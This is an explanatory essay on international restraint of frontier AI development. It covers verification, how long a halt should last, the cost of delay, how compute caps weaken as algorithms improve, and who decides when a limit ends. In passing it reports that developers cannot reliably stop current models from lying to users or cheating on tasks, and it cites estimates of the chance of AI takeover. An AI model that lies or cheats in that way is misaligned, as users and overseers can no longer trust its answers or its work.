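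A ban on finishing a more capable model during the wait would be easier to check. Inspectors would look for large training runs, as they would under a temporary halt, and would not have to judge anyone's purpose. Reinforcement learning would remain a problem, because it can look like ordinary use. The rule would also stop some harmless training. Governments that don't trust each other may still prefer it to a more precise rule that depends on believing the companies it restrains.

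Chinese and American researchers have begun to work on these choices together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) turn broad aims into specific claims that another country could check, then compare human oversight, technical proofs and controls on infrastructure as ways to check them. They conclude that both governments and the industry will need to help test which arrangements are practical and acceptable to both sides.

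## How long restraint can last and when it should end

Even governments that could check each other's data centres would have to decide how long to hold back. That depends on what they want to achieve in the meantime and how long a limit keeps working as AI research advances.

### What the time is for

Alignment research is the main reason to want more time, and how much time it needs depends on who does the work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but speaks only for himself, points out that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. If the problem is hard and only people work on it, they will need a very long time. He would rather have AI systems do most of the research, so an agreement has to leave them enough computing power.

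Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to count on this, because the first AGI systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. Yudkowsky and Soares would first use the time to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects any biological method to take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop it and then wait for the enhanced people to do the research. Emulated brains could work faster, but he cites a 2025 estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation.

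Security work is quicker. Anthropic will add more than 100 people to the dozens of technical staff it has already moved to security and related work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Better security also makes a delay more useful, because a rival that steals a finished model doesn't have to build its own. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American companies can't yet keep out state-backed spies. Slowing down while they fix this might therefore leave the United States with a larger lead than racing would.

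Scher and colleagues think that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, leaders would probably want at least several years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

Someone also has to learn how to tell when the next step is safe. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) warns that research on AI risks could easily take decades to mature. He suggests that companies adopt rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. This could be much faster, but it only works if early mistakes are survivable.

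### From six weeks to several decades

| Length | Who proposes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least six weeks | Anthropic, for its next model | To improve security and alignment work before training |
| About a year | AI Futures Project, if the United States acts alone | China would catch up after that |
| One or two years | Amodei, in September | Current models can teach researchers a great deal about alignment |
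| Perhaps a decade | AI Futures Project, under an international deal | Safety research and governments need time to adapt |
| Possibly decades | MIRI | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence |

The one-year figure is how long the United States could pause without losing its lead, which may be less time than safety requires. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and algorithms. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that under the project's plan for a verified slowdown by both countries, development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

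Amodei and MIRI disagree about what kind of problem alignment is. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models and would use the extra time for alignment, testing, better day-to-day operations and the study of what happens inside models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If the failures of today's models resemble those of the models that could cause a catastrophe, a year or two of finding and fixing them should help a lot. Mowshowitz replies that this works only if careful operations and moderate caution are enough to make AI safe.

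Scher and colleagues share MIRI's view that weaker systems won't reveal the hardest problems. They also take it as a bad sign that developers can't reliably stop today's models from lying to users or cheating on tasks. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Because experts disagree so much about how hard the problems are, Scher and colleagues would prepare for a long halt that leaders could later shorten. Barnett and Scher allow for a halt that lasts centuries.

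The next few generations of models could provide some evidence about Amodei's estimate of a year or two. It becomes more plausible if methods that make one generation honest keep working on the next, and looks far too short if those methods fail on every new generation.

A year of delay is also worth more at some stages than at others. The AI Futures Project would save most of the slowdown for the period after AI has fully automated coding, when the risk is higher and the models can help more with safety research. MIRI would stop earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous.

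### What another year costs

Waiting has a downside even if everyone keeps to the agreement, because safe superintelligence might prevent many of the deaths that occur in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's eight billion. In a 2026 analysis that Carlsmith discusses, Nick Bostrom considered only the interests of people alive today. He found that they would generally gain from a delay of at most a few years once developers had the most advanced systems they could make safe. Even if the initial risk were 99%, the best length of delay would depend mainly on how fast the risk fell.

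Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to civilisation as a whole. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. If safe superintelligence would eliminate that danger, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. For someone who counts only the deaths of people alive today, the year's delay has to lower the risk from AI by about 0.75 points.

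Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that safety work halves this risk at a steady rate. The best length of delay is then roughly:

| Time needed to halve the risk | Counting only deaths of people alive today | Counting only the survival of civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 years | 7 years |
| 5 years | 9 years | 24 years |
| 50 years | No delay | 73 years |

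If alignment research is very slow, people who would die before it succeeds gain little by waiting. The case for a halt of several decades therefore rests mainly on the interests of future generations. Carlsmith gives these a lot of weight and thinks a delay of at least a few years, and possibly many more, would be worthwhile.

The results depend heavily on the assumptions. Bostrom assumes people have an average of 40 years left and so sets the yearly risk of death at 2.5%, which would reduce the nine years in the table to less than one. Other dangers could grow during the delay, for example if existing AI makes it easier to create a pandemic. If existing AI instead helps doctors and improves defences against pandemics, waiting does less harm.

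### Why a fixed compute cap weakens

A cap on training compute holds back capability only as long as the same amount of computing power produces much the same model. Better algorithms keep changing that. If the cap is *R* times below the largest training run so far, and algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, a capped run will match that largest run after

log *R* ÷ log *g* years.

If the largest training run had used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP when governments adopted the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement, the limit would be 500 times lower than that run. If algorithmic efficiency then improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the best permitted model would be as capable as the largest earlier one after about 5.7 years. At sixfold a year, it would take about 3.5 years.

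The true rate is very uncertain. Both Carlsmith and MIRI rely on a 2024 study in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly efficiency gain of about 2.8 times, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

| How far the cap is below the largest run | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
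|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.9 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |
| 100 times | 7.8 years | 4.4 years | 2.8 years |
| 500 times | 10.5 years | 6.0 years | 3.7 years |

The same calculation shows how long a leader can pause before a secret project catches up. Carlsmith notes that a rogue developer with 10% of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half years.

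A single discovery could shorten any of these periods. Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving in compute. Another advance of that size would cut the 5.7 years to 3.9.

The past trend might not continue under a cap. Researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, and Barnett and Scher add that good ideas may become harder to find. But a shortage of chips might push researchers to put more effort into finding efficient methods, and AI could do much of the searching.

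If the trend continues, governments will have to keep lowering the cap. To hold capability steady against a threefold yearly gain, they would have to reduce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years. The 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft lets people keep unmonitored could perform that many operations in about three days. After ten years, one H100 could reach the lowered limit in less than five hours. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers, and Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible.

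This is why MIRI's draft also restricts research. Carlsmith thinks rival states could hardly verify such a restriction, and that the surveillance needed to be highly confident it was being followed would be "extremely scary in itself". He expects that a large coalition would prevent world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling only chips and tightening its limits over time. That would be long enough for Amodei's year or two, but probably not for a halt of several decades, unless governments also controlled research or progress in algorithms slowed sharply.

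### What happens when the limit is lifted

Chips and ideas can accumulate during a halt. Suppose a halt lasts five years, and that each year the stock of chips doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient. When the halt ends, a developer could train a model with 2⁵ × 3⁵, or 7,776, times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the largest model before it. Without the halt, developers would have reached the same level over five years and could have studied many models along the way.

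Some kinds of pause would add to this store. The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers. That would keep revenue coming in but also give companies a reason to keep buying chips, which they could switch to training later. They might also generate training data in advance.

Something similar happened with nuclear weapons tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958, but preparations for further tests continued during the pause. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest explosion ever set off.

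Restraint can still be useful even if chips accumulate. In the example, developers reach the same level no earlier than they would have without a cap, and safety researchers have had five years to prepare. The jump could also be much smaller. If limits on research held the yearly gain in algorithms to 1.5 times and the stock of chips grew by only 20% a year, effective compute would be about 19 times as high after five years.

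Governments could also lift the limit in stages. If they let effective compute triple every six months, developers would take about four years to use up the 7,776-fold increase, and evaluators could study each new generation. Carlsmith prefers this approach to a single pause, because the restraint would still apply at every new level.

Lifting the limit in stages works only if the agreement is still in force. If it collapses, every developer has a reason to use all its chips at once. The AI Futures Project has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for international deals. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and chip factories, which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They left this out of their draft because people would lose the AI they already use safely.

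### When a temporary limit becomes permanent

Some people want a permanent ban, such as the one in Casar and Sanders's bill. Others fear that a limit meant to be temporary would never end, in which case people could lose most of what advanced AI might offer. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

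A limit can become permanent if nobody can meet the conditions for lifting it. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely. A determined minority of scientists could block that consensus indefinitely. Carlsmith warns against demanding near-proof of safety, because the world remains exposed to other dangers while it waits.

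Temporary rules can also last simply because leaders keep renewing them. In 1992 the US Congress suspended nuclear tests for nine months, but the suspension lasted more than thirty years. Most people welcomed this, but an unnecessary limit on AI could survive in the same way.

Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, but doubts that humanity could keep to such a decision. Algorithms would keep improving, and some project would probably escape control. A halt meant to last several decades seems more likely to break down early than to become permanent. If each of two governments has an independent 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, their agreement has a 35% chance of lasting five years and a 12% chance of lasting ten.

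During a halt, people could still get some of the benefits of AI from the specialised systems that MIRI would allow. Others hope that powerful but less independent "tool AI" could do much of what people want from superintelligence. Carlsmith suspects that relying on tool AI would mean giving up more than its supporters hope.

### Who decides when it ends

| Exit rule | Who decides | How someone could abuse it |
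|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Negotiators, in advance | Developers prepare to race as soon as the limit ends |
| Safety case | Independent assessors | Companies or officials pressure the assessors |
| Vote by the parties | Governments | A government votes for whatever helps it get ahead |
| Risk-mitigating technology | Whoever the agreement authorises to judge it | The owner uses the technology to dominate others |

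A fixed end date protects best against a limit becoming permanent. Carlsmith suggests sunset clauses, under which powers expire unless somebody renews them, to keep institutions from becoming entrenched. But researchers may not be ready when the limit ends, and a fixed date tells developers exactly when to have their chips and data ready. Anthropic's delay runs until January, but the company can extend it if researchers need more time.

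A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. In Carlsmith's version for a single country, a company would submit one to a neutral body before each potentially dangerous step. The body would protect the company's secrets and would not build AI, much as an aviation regulator certifies aircraft without making them. According to Diario TI, Amodei's proposed law would similarly have a qualified agency set capability thresholds, but he gives no figures.

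The AI Futures Project proposes expressing the assessment as a number. Several outside groups with employee-level access would estimate the risk from each company's work over a future period, and the government would enforce a limit on the weighted average of the estimates. In the project's example, a full-speed takeoff lasting 18 months carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers that to about 40%. With three companies, the limit for each is a risk of roughly 1% a month.

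That is an enormous risk by the standards of other industries. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A monthly limit also lets risk build up. If the risks are independent, three companies at 1% a month reach a total risk of 42% in 18 months and 60% in 30. A slower takeoff would therefore make people safer only if the monthly limit were lower.

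The assessors' judgement is hard to check. A company can press them to call its models safe, and a government can use them to punish a company it dislikes. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a compute limit is harder to abuse, because it applies equally to everyone and makes corruption easier to spot.

Safety cases are even harder to use between rival states, because a convincing one may reveal how a developer trains its models. Washington and Beijing would each fear that the other's assessors would pass those methods home, where a secret project could use them to catch up. Governments could test finished models in a neutral data centre, but that would not settle whether the training methods were safe. If they shared all their methods instead, the leading country would give up its advantage in algorithms.

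If governments vote on when to lift the limit, they don't have to agree on a technical test. But a country that is behind may vote to keep the limit while it catches up, and one that is ahead may vote to lift it. If lifting the limit requires both the United States and China to agree, either can keep it in place. If either can lift it alone, the limit ends as soon as the less cautious government wants it to.

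The best reason to end restraint would be that a risk-mitigating technology had removed the danger. But someone would have to build it first, possibly using the kind of AI that the limit forbids, and others would have to be able to confirm that it works. Scher and colleagues doubt that defensive technology alone will ever be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may always take fewer resources to launch than to stop. They would consider lifting the halt after alignment researchers had a record of success spanning several years and agreed on methods for superintelligence. They also suggest requiring strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue the work.

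Any of these rules may have to be relaxed if a secret project is catching up. Suppose a monitored project has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a secret project that would finish first if the monitored one waited has a 60% chance. Waiting for the monitored project's risk to fall to 1% could then be worse than letting it proceed. Carlsmith accepts that standards may have to change in this way. But a government that wants to resume development has a reason to exaggerate what its rival is hiding, so inspectors would need to check the claim before anyone relaxed the rules.
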